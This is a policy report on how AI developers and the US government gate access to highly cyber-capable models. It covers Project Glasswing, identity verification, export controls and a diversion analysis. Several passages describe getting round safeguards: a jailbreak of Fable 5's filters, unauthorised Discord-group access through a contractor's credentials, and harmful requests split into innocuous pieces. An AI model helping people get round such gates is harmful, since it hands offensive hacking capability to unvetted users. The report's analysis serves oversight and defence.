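# Partner whitelists and identity verification as ways to release AI models with dangerous capabilities

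## Two ways to gate a dangerous model and how to judge them

An AI company that builds a model that could do serious harm in the wrong hands can keep it to itself, sell it to everyone, or gate it by restricting who can use it. Two kinds of gate spread through the industry in 2026, mainly for models that can break into computer systems. A partner whitelist admits only organisations that the developer or a government has chosen by name. Identity verification lets anyone apply and admits those who prove who they are and, in stricter forms, what work they do. Drug regulators, pharmacies and laboratories have used comparable gates for decades to control medicines that people abuse and materials that could become weapons, and they have a far longer record of what goes wrong than AI companies do.

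### Why a developer would hold a model back

Nearly all software contains flaws, and some let an attacker crash a machine, read its files or take it over. To use a flaw, an attacker must find it and then develop an exploit, the precise input that makes the flaw do what the attacker wants. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats these as separate skills. Until early 2026, the leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them.

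Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not put on general sale, could do both. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced 181 working exploits from known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, a task at which its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a finished exploit by morning. The overnight exploits matter more for release policy than the Firefox count, because the scarcity of expertise had until then limited how many people could mount such attacks.

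Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that exploit development was one of the main reasons for the limited release of Mythos Preview. They ran the model on ExploitBench, an academic test built from 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview got as far as running code of its choosing on 21 of them. No other model did so on any of the flaws under the standard set-up.

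A developer cannot simply remove the dangerous half of this ability, because it is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic never trained the model specifically to write exploits, and that the skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning that also made the model better at repairing flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and a working exploit is often the quickest proof that it needs repair. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks, use the same techniques as criminals. Defenders also need this ability on a large scale. In remarks reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major technology suppliers now fix hundreds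 of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month.

This is the argument for a gate instead of a ban. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, programs that throw random input at software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect the same to happen with language models in the long run. They worry about the period before then, and want defenders of the most important systems to have a head start.

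The head start is short. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within six to twelve months. In December the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a trial of OpenAI's models on a hardened simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's safeguards (trained refusals and surrounding filters that block risky requests), so the result measures the capability OpenAI is gating rather than what an ordinary customer gets. The value of a head start also depends on how well defenders can use it. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers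 can, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

### The two gates and what they check

Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that refusing bad requests is not enough to replace a gate, because many requests can't be judged harmful or harmless without knowing who is asking and why. A question about which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to help a virus evade those antibodies. A filter that reads only the text will refuse some honest people and let through attackers who split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or lie about their job. Wybitul proposes making sensitive answers depend on evidence that is harder to fake, such as an identity document or a professional certificate.

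Anthropic now sells its strongest model this way. Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is open to vetted organisations, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. The public version has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. Each version is an access tier, a level of access with its own entry checks and permitted uses, so passing those checks changes which refusals apply to a user.

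A partner whitelist admits only organisations the developer chooses to approach, whereas identity verification, however strict, lets an unknown firm apply under published criteria and expect a decision. Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to named launch partners and over 40 other organisations, began as a partner whitelist. OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program take applications, so they count as identity verification.

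"Checking" a user can mean four things: confirming that there is a real person behind the account, verifying that they are who they claim to be, assessing whether their purpose is legitimate, and monitoring what they do once they have access. Developers easily confuse these, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes at least two of them. To check purpose, it suggests that developers ask users to state their intended use and then review it, much as research institutions review dual-use experiments. For identity and trustworthiness, it points to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who is opening an account.

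A developer that draws up a whitelist mostly judges why each organisation wants the model. A company that maintains an operating system, for example, has an obvious reason to look for security flaws in it. But the developer may know little about the employees who will use the model, so it relies on the partner to know them, manage their accounts and notice if one of them misuses it.

Under identity verification, individuals apply for access and prove who they are. OpenAI asks applicants for a government identity document and a know-your-customer check, and since September 2026 it has also required a login key tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. These steps give good evidence that an applicant exists and is the person named on the document, but very little evidence of intent, since a criminal can hold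 a valid passport. Stricter forms try to establish the applicant's purpose by requiring proof of employment or a professional licence. Wybitul's scheme for biology requires an identity check for access to moderately risky material and a biosafety certificate for the riskiest.

Monitoring users after they gain access is separate from both entry checks. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos use for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though eligible Cyber Verification Program customers who already had a no-retention arrangement may keep that arrangement for now. OpenAI may restrict its more permissive models where it cannot see how they are used, such as when a customer reaches them through another company's platform.

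The two companies started from different views of who should choose the users. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks for thousands of individuals. This principle is attractive and addresses a real weakness of whitelists, which favour firms the developer has already heard of. Yet the same announcement initially limited OpenAI's most permissive cyber model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. As models become more capable, proof of identity seems weaker evidence that a user can be trusted, and even a company committed to open application moves back towards selecting its users.

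### Diversion, compliance burden and wrongful exclusion

A gate can fail by allowing diversion, by being too burdensome to pass, or by keeping out people who should have access. Diversion happens when a controlled thing goes from an approved holder to a person or use that was not approved. The term comes from medicine, where the standard cases are a patient who sells pills or a nurse who steals them. With AI, the holder may lend or resell a login, have it stolen, or switch from testing an employer's network to attacking someone else's. Diversion also includes applicants who lie about their purpose to get in, and straw buyers, who pass the check honestly and then hand the account to someone else. A market for such accounts already exists. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC named illegal resellers of model access as one of the things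 supporting a rise in AI-assisted attacks.

Compliance burden is the time, money and delay that a gate imposes on applicants, holders and those who run it. An identity check costs under $2 a user by Wybitul's figures. Obtaining a professional certificate can take far longer than passing that check. Whitelists also impose a burden, even without an application form. Axios reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

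Wrongful exclusion occurs when someone with a legitimate need is refused access or deterred from seeking it. Wybitul gives the example of a researcher in a country that does not issue the required certificate. Deterrence is harder to count than refusal because someone who looks at the form and gives up leaves no record.

American medicines law already requires a regulator to weigh burden and exclusion against safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, when a medicine's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. A REMS may require only a leaflet, but heavier requirements may restrict the medicine to specially certified prescribers and pharmacies, or to patients on a registry. Under the U.S. Code's section *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, these heavier requirements must be proportionate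 to the risk and must not unduly burden patients' access, especially for people who are seriously ill or live in rural or underserved areas. They must also minimise the burden on the health system as far as practicable.

A registrant is a person or organisation officially registered to handle a controlled substance. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) keeps the register for controlled drugs. *Insights from a National Survey on Controlled Substance Diversion Practices* explains that a registered hospital is responsible for the drugs at every step of their use, including what its own staff do with them.

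Of the three measures, official figures are most misleading on diversion, which they undercount. A case enters the record only if someone notices it, can show that it happened, and chooses to report it. Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of stimulant and buprenorphine diversion and strategies to address it*, interviewed 21 American doctors who prescribe stimulants, most of whom also prescribe the addiction medicine buprenorphine. Many thought diversion was common, but very few had ever reported a suspected case to law enforcement. They rarely had proof, reporting took time, and some feared losing patients or ending up in court. Twenty-one interviews cannot yield a national rate, but they show how suspected cases can go unrecorded. Diversion is also hard to measure in hospitals. The review *Controlled Substance Waste* describes the true extent of diversion as unknown,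 cites estimates that a tenth or more of health professionals have diverted drugs, and notes that hospital cases can go unnoticed for long periods.

An AI company's partner has the same reasons to stay silent, and it also fears losing its place on the whitelist. A low count may therefore mean that few leaks happened or that nobody looked hard for them. A developer that monitors closely will record more diversion than one that does not.

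Formal evaluation may still provide little evidence of whether a programme reduces harm. Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato (2020), in *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*, sorted the 540 measures in 18 REMS assessment plans by what they measured. The median plan had 18 measures of how the programme was running, such as completed training, and two or three of the programme's effect on patients. A developer's count of verified users is also a measure of process, which is easier to count than harm.

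### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented, but the size of the whitelist is realistic. Axios reported that Anthropic's whitelist included more than 200 companies and governments by June 2026.

Suppose one developer whitelists 200 organisations with 50 users each, or 10,000 people in total. If 0.1% of them leak their access in a year, that is 10 leaks. A second developer uses identity verification and receives 100,000 applications, 200 of them from malicious people. The checks catch 60% of the malicious applicants, so 80 get in. Of the 99,800 honest users, 0.1% lend or lose their accounts, which adds about 100 leaks for a total of about 180. Identity verification therefore serves ten times as many people as the whitelist, but has about 18 leaks per 10,000 users instead of 10.

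The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Whitelist: leaks per 10,000 users | Identity verification: leaks per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 |
| Checks catch 90% of malicious applicants | 10 | 12 |
| Checks catch none | 10 | 30 |
| Malicious applicants number 2,000, not 200 | 10 | 91 |
| 1% of honest users leak, at both gates | 100 | 108 |
| 0.2% leak at the whitelist only | 20 | 18 |

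The comparison depends most on the number of malicious applicants. A tenfold increase in them widens the gap between the gates from 8 leaks per 10,000 users to 81. A tenfold increase in carelessness causes more leaks at the verification gate (1,078 a year, against 898 from the same increase in malicious applicants), but it affects both gates equally, so the gap stays the same. Even perfect checks would only bring identity verification down to 10 leaks per 10,000 users, level with the whitelist. The whitelist's lead is fragile, since it disappears if partner employees leak at 0.18% instead of 0.1%.

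A developer cannot know in advance how many malicious applicants there will be, and more attackers will apply for access to a more capable model. Attackers can also reapply under different names. If each of the 200 can try up to three times, and each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, about 157 get in instead of 80, so a check that stops 60% of attempts stops only about 22% of attackers.

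The whitelist wrongly excludes far more people. If all 99,800 honest applicants have a legitimate need and the whitelist's 10,000 users come from among them, it excludes 89,800 people to prevent 170 leaks, or about 530 people per leak. Identity verification would also exclude some honest people, nearly 5,000 if the checks wrongly refused 5% of them. Whether excluding 530 people per leak is justified depends on how much harm one leak can do. It is hard to defend if a borrowed account mostly yields attacks that ordinary security practice would stop, but many people would accept it if a single account can take down a hospital network.

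## Project Glasswing: Anthropic's list of partners

In June 2026, Project Glasswing reached 200 organisations, the same number as in that example, after starting with about a quarter as many. When Anthropic opened the programme on April 7, it named twelve launch partners, counting itself. Three ran large cloud platforms (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), and four made devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, Cisco, Broadcom and NVIDIA). The rest were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system. More than 40 other organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement.

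### How the list worked

Anthropic looked for organisations that build or maintain software that many others depend on. A flaw in a common operating system affects a huge number of machines, so one repair by its maker protects many people outside the programme. This reasoning fits most of the launch partners, but it fits JPMorganChase less well because a bank's code mostly runs inside the bank. The announcement gave no detailed entry criteria and no way for companies to apply. Maintainers of open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) could ask for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

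Anthropic described the work it expected from partners rather than listing permitted uses. Partners would look for weaknesses in their own core systems, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks and run penetration tests. The 40-odd additional organisations could scan open-source software as well as their own. Penetration tests required a model that would write exploits, and Anthropic had to trust partners to use it only on appropriate targets.

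Places were limited, but partners paid little to use the model at first. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, and gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the preview, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. They could use the model directly from Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These platforms were convenient for firms that already had accounts there, but Anthropic also had to rely on those companies' account controls to keep unauthorised users out.

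The April announcement set no public security conditions for partners. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic required about 150 new organisations to meet its security requirements before they got access, but did not say what the requirements were. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and hardware. Anthropic also came closer to stating a criterion for selection. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

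### A public version and a restricted one

In the same June 2 post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model of this class to everyone. A week later it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked answers in high-risk areas of cybersecurity and biology and in most cases passed the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said the company released it then because it had become more confident in the safeguards, which it had tested extensively against attempts to get round them. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), organisations that already had Mythos Preview received Claude Mythos 5, which had some of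 the safeguards lifted.

The split let outsiders, who could not use the model at all before June 9, use it for almost anything except the work that Glasswing was for. By Anthropic's early figures, at least 95% of Fable sessions never fell back on the weaker model. That figure covers all users, most of whom never ask about security, so it does not show how often Fable fell back when legitimate penetration testers used it. Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would go to Opus.

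It also created a second way to reach the dangerous capability. Instead of getting inside a partner organisation, someone could try to defeat Fable's safeguards from an ordinary account. The whitelist therefore keeps the capability from outsiders only as far as those safeguards hold.

A US government directive interrupted access to both models in June, and in August Anthropic added another way to provide access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users talk to the model directly, because a malicious user can then steer it. Anthropic therefore began working with security firms to put Mythos 5 inside their products, as it did with its own code scanner, Claude Security. A customer of such a product might receive a list of suggested repairs but have no way to ask for an exploit. This lets a hospital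 or a small utility benefit from Mythos without being on the partner list, provided that the product confines the model to its task. It is much less useful to a penetration tester, whose job requires the exploit.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each within a month, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

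Mozilla's figure is more informative than the 10,000 total because it counts repaired flaws. Anthropic did not break down the larger total by partner or publish how many of those flaws the partners had fixed. It explained that the industry normally keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that users can update before attackers learn of it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that the company was asking readers to take its word. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic partly concedes this, saying that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws. But it bases its case for restricting Mythos more on the ability to exploit flaws, where its tests showed a far wider gap between Mythos and other models.

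Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects, for which Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has found and reported. A company such as Microsoft or Cisco can find and repair a flaw in its own product without appearing in Anthropic's figures (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the number of reports on the first day, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, noted how many of those flaws had a confirmed patch. The table compares those early figures with the latest ones.

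| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down. By November the 90-day window had passed for all flaws reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch, although some of the early reports may have been duplicates that Anthropic later removed from its count.

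Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck was more critical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with the 37,966 candidates, a rate of about 0.6%. That comparison is unfair to Anthropic, because maintainers had received only 5,087 reports and cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about. The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that has never matched the totals on its dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already reported 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when the dashboard showed 421. Between then and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Garrity's claim that repairs have stalled therefore depends on which of Anthropic's two records is right.

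Garrity's claims about quality are better supported. Anthropic's dashboard counts 94.2% of the flaws reviewed by outside security firms as real, but this includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. Among the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic acknowledges in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its own earlier ones.

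Some of the work of checking reports falls on people who never asked for a place on the list. Nearly two-thirds of the flaws reported by November went to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he had worked through 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, while six were real but of low severity. Curl is unusually well examined, so its results may be worse than average, but they show that a report a model can produce easily may take a volunteer hours to check.

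Large vendors seem to be coping better. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, counts 975 security advisories in Microsoft's monthly release for September and 1,415 in October, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how many of these came from Mythos rather than other tools or ordinary research. Still, the increase suggests that a company with paid engineers and control over its own code can release fixes faster than volunteer projects can. Anthropic saw the same difference among customers of its public models, who patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own software.

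The backlog is itself a risk. In November Anthropic had a list of more than 25,000 candidate flaws that no outside firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received. Many will prove to be false alarms or duplicates, but an attacker who stole the list would know where to look for weak points in software that much of the internet runs on.

### The leak of April 2026

Members of a private Discord forum were using Mythos Preview without authorisation from the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later, on April 21. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used this person's credentials to get in. They worked out where to find the model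 partly from information exposed in an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

The group reportedly avoided security work so it would not attract attention. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, it built simple websites instead. The group had used the model regularly since launch day and still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

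Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond that vendor. It did not mention the incident in its May 22 account of Glasswing's results or its June 2 announcement of the expansion, nor did it say in either post how the investigation ended or whether it had changed its rules for contractors. Anthropic included security requirements for new partners in the June announcement but did not connect them to the incident.

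This was diversion by an insider at a supplier. Nobody needed a forged identity or a new attack on Anthropic's servers, and none of the reports blames a Glasswing partner. The contractor's employee had a legitimate reason to hold credentials, which other people then used. Choosing partners carefully does not prevent this, because evaluators, contractors and cloud providers also need access and are not on the list. If the group did have to guess the model's location, Anthropic or its vendor was also relying on that location staying secret, when it should have required a separate permission for each model.

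Detection also failed, since no one cut the group off during two weeks of regular use. Monitoring for attacks will tend to miss people who build websites, and it would equally miss an intruder who saved the access for later.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of employees at the chosen companies probably had access. He expected the risk to grow with every addition to the list. That is sound in general, but this leak came through a contractor, before the list had grown. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group got in. One known leak is not enough to estimate how often leaks happen, and the model was used harmlessly in this case because of who happened to get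 in.

### Who stayed outside

The most awkward omission was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's main civilian cyber-defence agency, which helps protect critical systems. Tech Brew, citing Axios, reported in April that CISA had no access to Mythos, while the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage as well as defence, was already using it. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre reportedly had access too, and the Treasury was seeking it. The White House was said to be working on a version for more agencies. Anthropic had discussed the model's abilities with US officials before the launch. The reports do not establish whether Anthropic refused CISA, the agency never asked, or the government could not agree on who should have the model.

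Choosing partners whose code could affect 100 million people if it failed also excludes nearly every small business, although Lindner expected AI-assisted attacks to hurt smaller firms most. These firms benefit when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a product they use, but those repairs don't fix flaws in software the firms wrote themselves.

Geography also affected access. All eleven outside launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and Anthropic argued in the April announcement that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The June expansion reached somewhat beyond the United States, but banks and power companies in most countries still had no partner nearby and no application form.

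Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects on behalf of their maintainers, gave money to the maintainers' foundations and in August promised another $35 million in credits. Some maintainers could apply for access to the model. Many others received only its findings, so they had to check and repair the flaws with tools weaker than the model.

Firms that wanted a place could not easily tell why others had one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. Without published criteria, companies had little choice but to lobby for a place, and Axios found them doing so that spring.

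### The charge of picking winners

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity. Security firms have long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and Axios argued that they now also compete on access to models, which the AI companies grant. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and had Mythos from the first day. Any rival that Anthropic left out had to tell customers it was using a weaker model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners and also sold access to Mythos through their clouds.

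Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep the model scarce. A short list of famous customers makes good publicity, and the company filed confidentially to go public about a week before it released Fable. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

Anthropic answers that defenders needed a head start and had to act at once. In June it repeated its forecast that other companies would soon have models of this class, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. On that timetable, it made sense to begin with the organisations whose repairs would protect the most people, and to widen access later. The company said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools in the end. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. Bloomberg's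 editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the restricted release and the work with partners as public-spirited.

The head-start argument is strong for a company that maintains an operating system, because nobody else can repair it as quickly and the benefit reaches its competitors' customers too. The argument is weaker for security vendors. Early access helps them protect their clients, but it also helps them win clients from firms that may be just as competent. Urgency does not explain the secrecy either. Anthropic could have published its criteria and the names of willing partners without admitting more organisations, and rejected firms would have known what they lacked.

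Since the launch, the price of access has fallen from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, so fewer of those who qualify are unable to afford it. The selection process has changed more than the price. On October 6, Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications.

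## The US government's list of trusted partners

Anthropic chose its first partners on its own, but the US government soon began helping decide who gets the strongest models. On June 2, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to choose their early users together with the government. By the end of June, the administration had forced two Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models.

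### The terms of Executive Order 14409

The order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share results with developers and researchers, but outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible.

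The order also directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so defenders must also wait, although press accounts often describe the period as a wait before public release. If rival developers are six months behind, a full 30-day review uses up a sixth of the defenders' head start.

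Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but the clause rejects that approach. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that the government had no veto over launches, but warned that the voluntary terms might later appear in government contracts and industry guidance. The clause limits only the powers that this part of the order creates. Another provision preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

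### The June suspension and the limited releases

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On June 12 the Commerce Department used them in a letter ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

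The order's existence and scope are therefore well documented, but the reasons for it are not. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) relays reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak giving access to Mythos 5, and that the White House feared Chinese access. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

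Outside experts mostly heard one side of this dispute. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the suspension (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). His remarks count against the government's case, but they don't rule out that officials had other, secret evidence.

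On June 26 both companies announced limited releases. OpenAI offered its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 unnamed customers. AsiaOne reports that the administration had to approve the customers. OpenAI was vaguer in its own notice, which is quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It said it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had shared the participants with officials. Sharing names is less than seeking approval, but OpenAI also objected to "this kind of government access process" becoming the long-term default, which suggests that officials did more than read the list.

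Hours later, Anthropic said it could restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. This would make sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than they trusted the safeguards on a public model.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them. It kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). On July 8, twelve days after the limited launch of GPT-5.6, Axios reported that OpenAI had the administration's go-ahead for a broad release.

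### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The executive order had also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical systems. Its job was to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. The White House launched it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. The part of the order that creates the clearinghouse gives it no say over who may use a model.

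On July 17 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies got the latest models (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One unnamed person made the more specific claim that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving them. An unnamed White House official denied that the government approves releases, calling all engagement voluntary and saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

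Quartz (2026) and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* repeated the claim, but both relied on CNBC, so neither confirms it independently. CNBC also reported that the changes put the future of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt. Both companies kept running their own access programmes into the autumn, which weakens that prediction, though officials could still be approving names privately.

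The official's denial does not convincingly describe what happened in June. Anthropic had to obey a legal order on June 12, and OpenAI received its request while its main competitor's best models were still offline. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, argues that the suspension is a standing threat to every developer. Nobody has shown that officials voiced such a threat, but the suspension alone could make a company hesitate to refuse a request.

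In August the administration finished the voluntary framework and kept it private. A White House official said the administration had met the deadline but would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, August 4, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Three unnamed sources said there were no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

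Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about the briefings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers would submit models nearly ready to launch. Officials would hold them in high-security environments, log who used them, and limit access even for the developer's own employees. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that models whose weights anyone can download are exempt.

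The names of the trusted partners were also missing, whereas Anthropic had at least named Glasswing's launch partners. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after in corporate America and reported widespread confusion about the programme. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on September 10 that the White House still had not released the framework.

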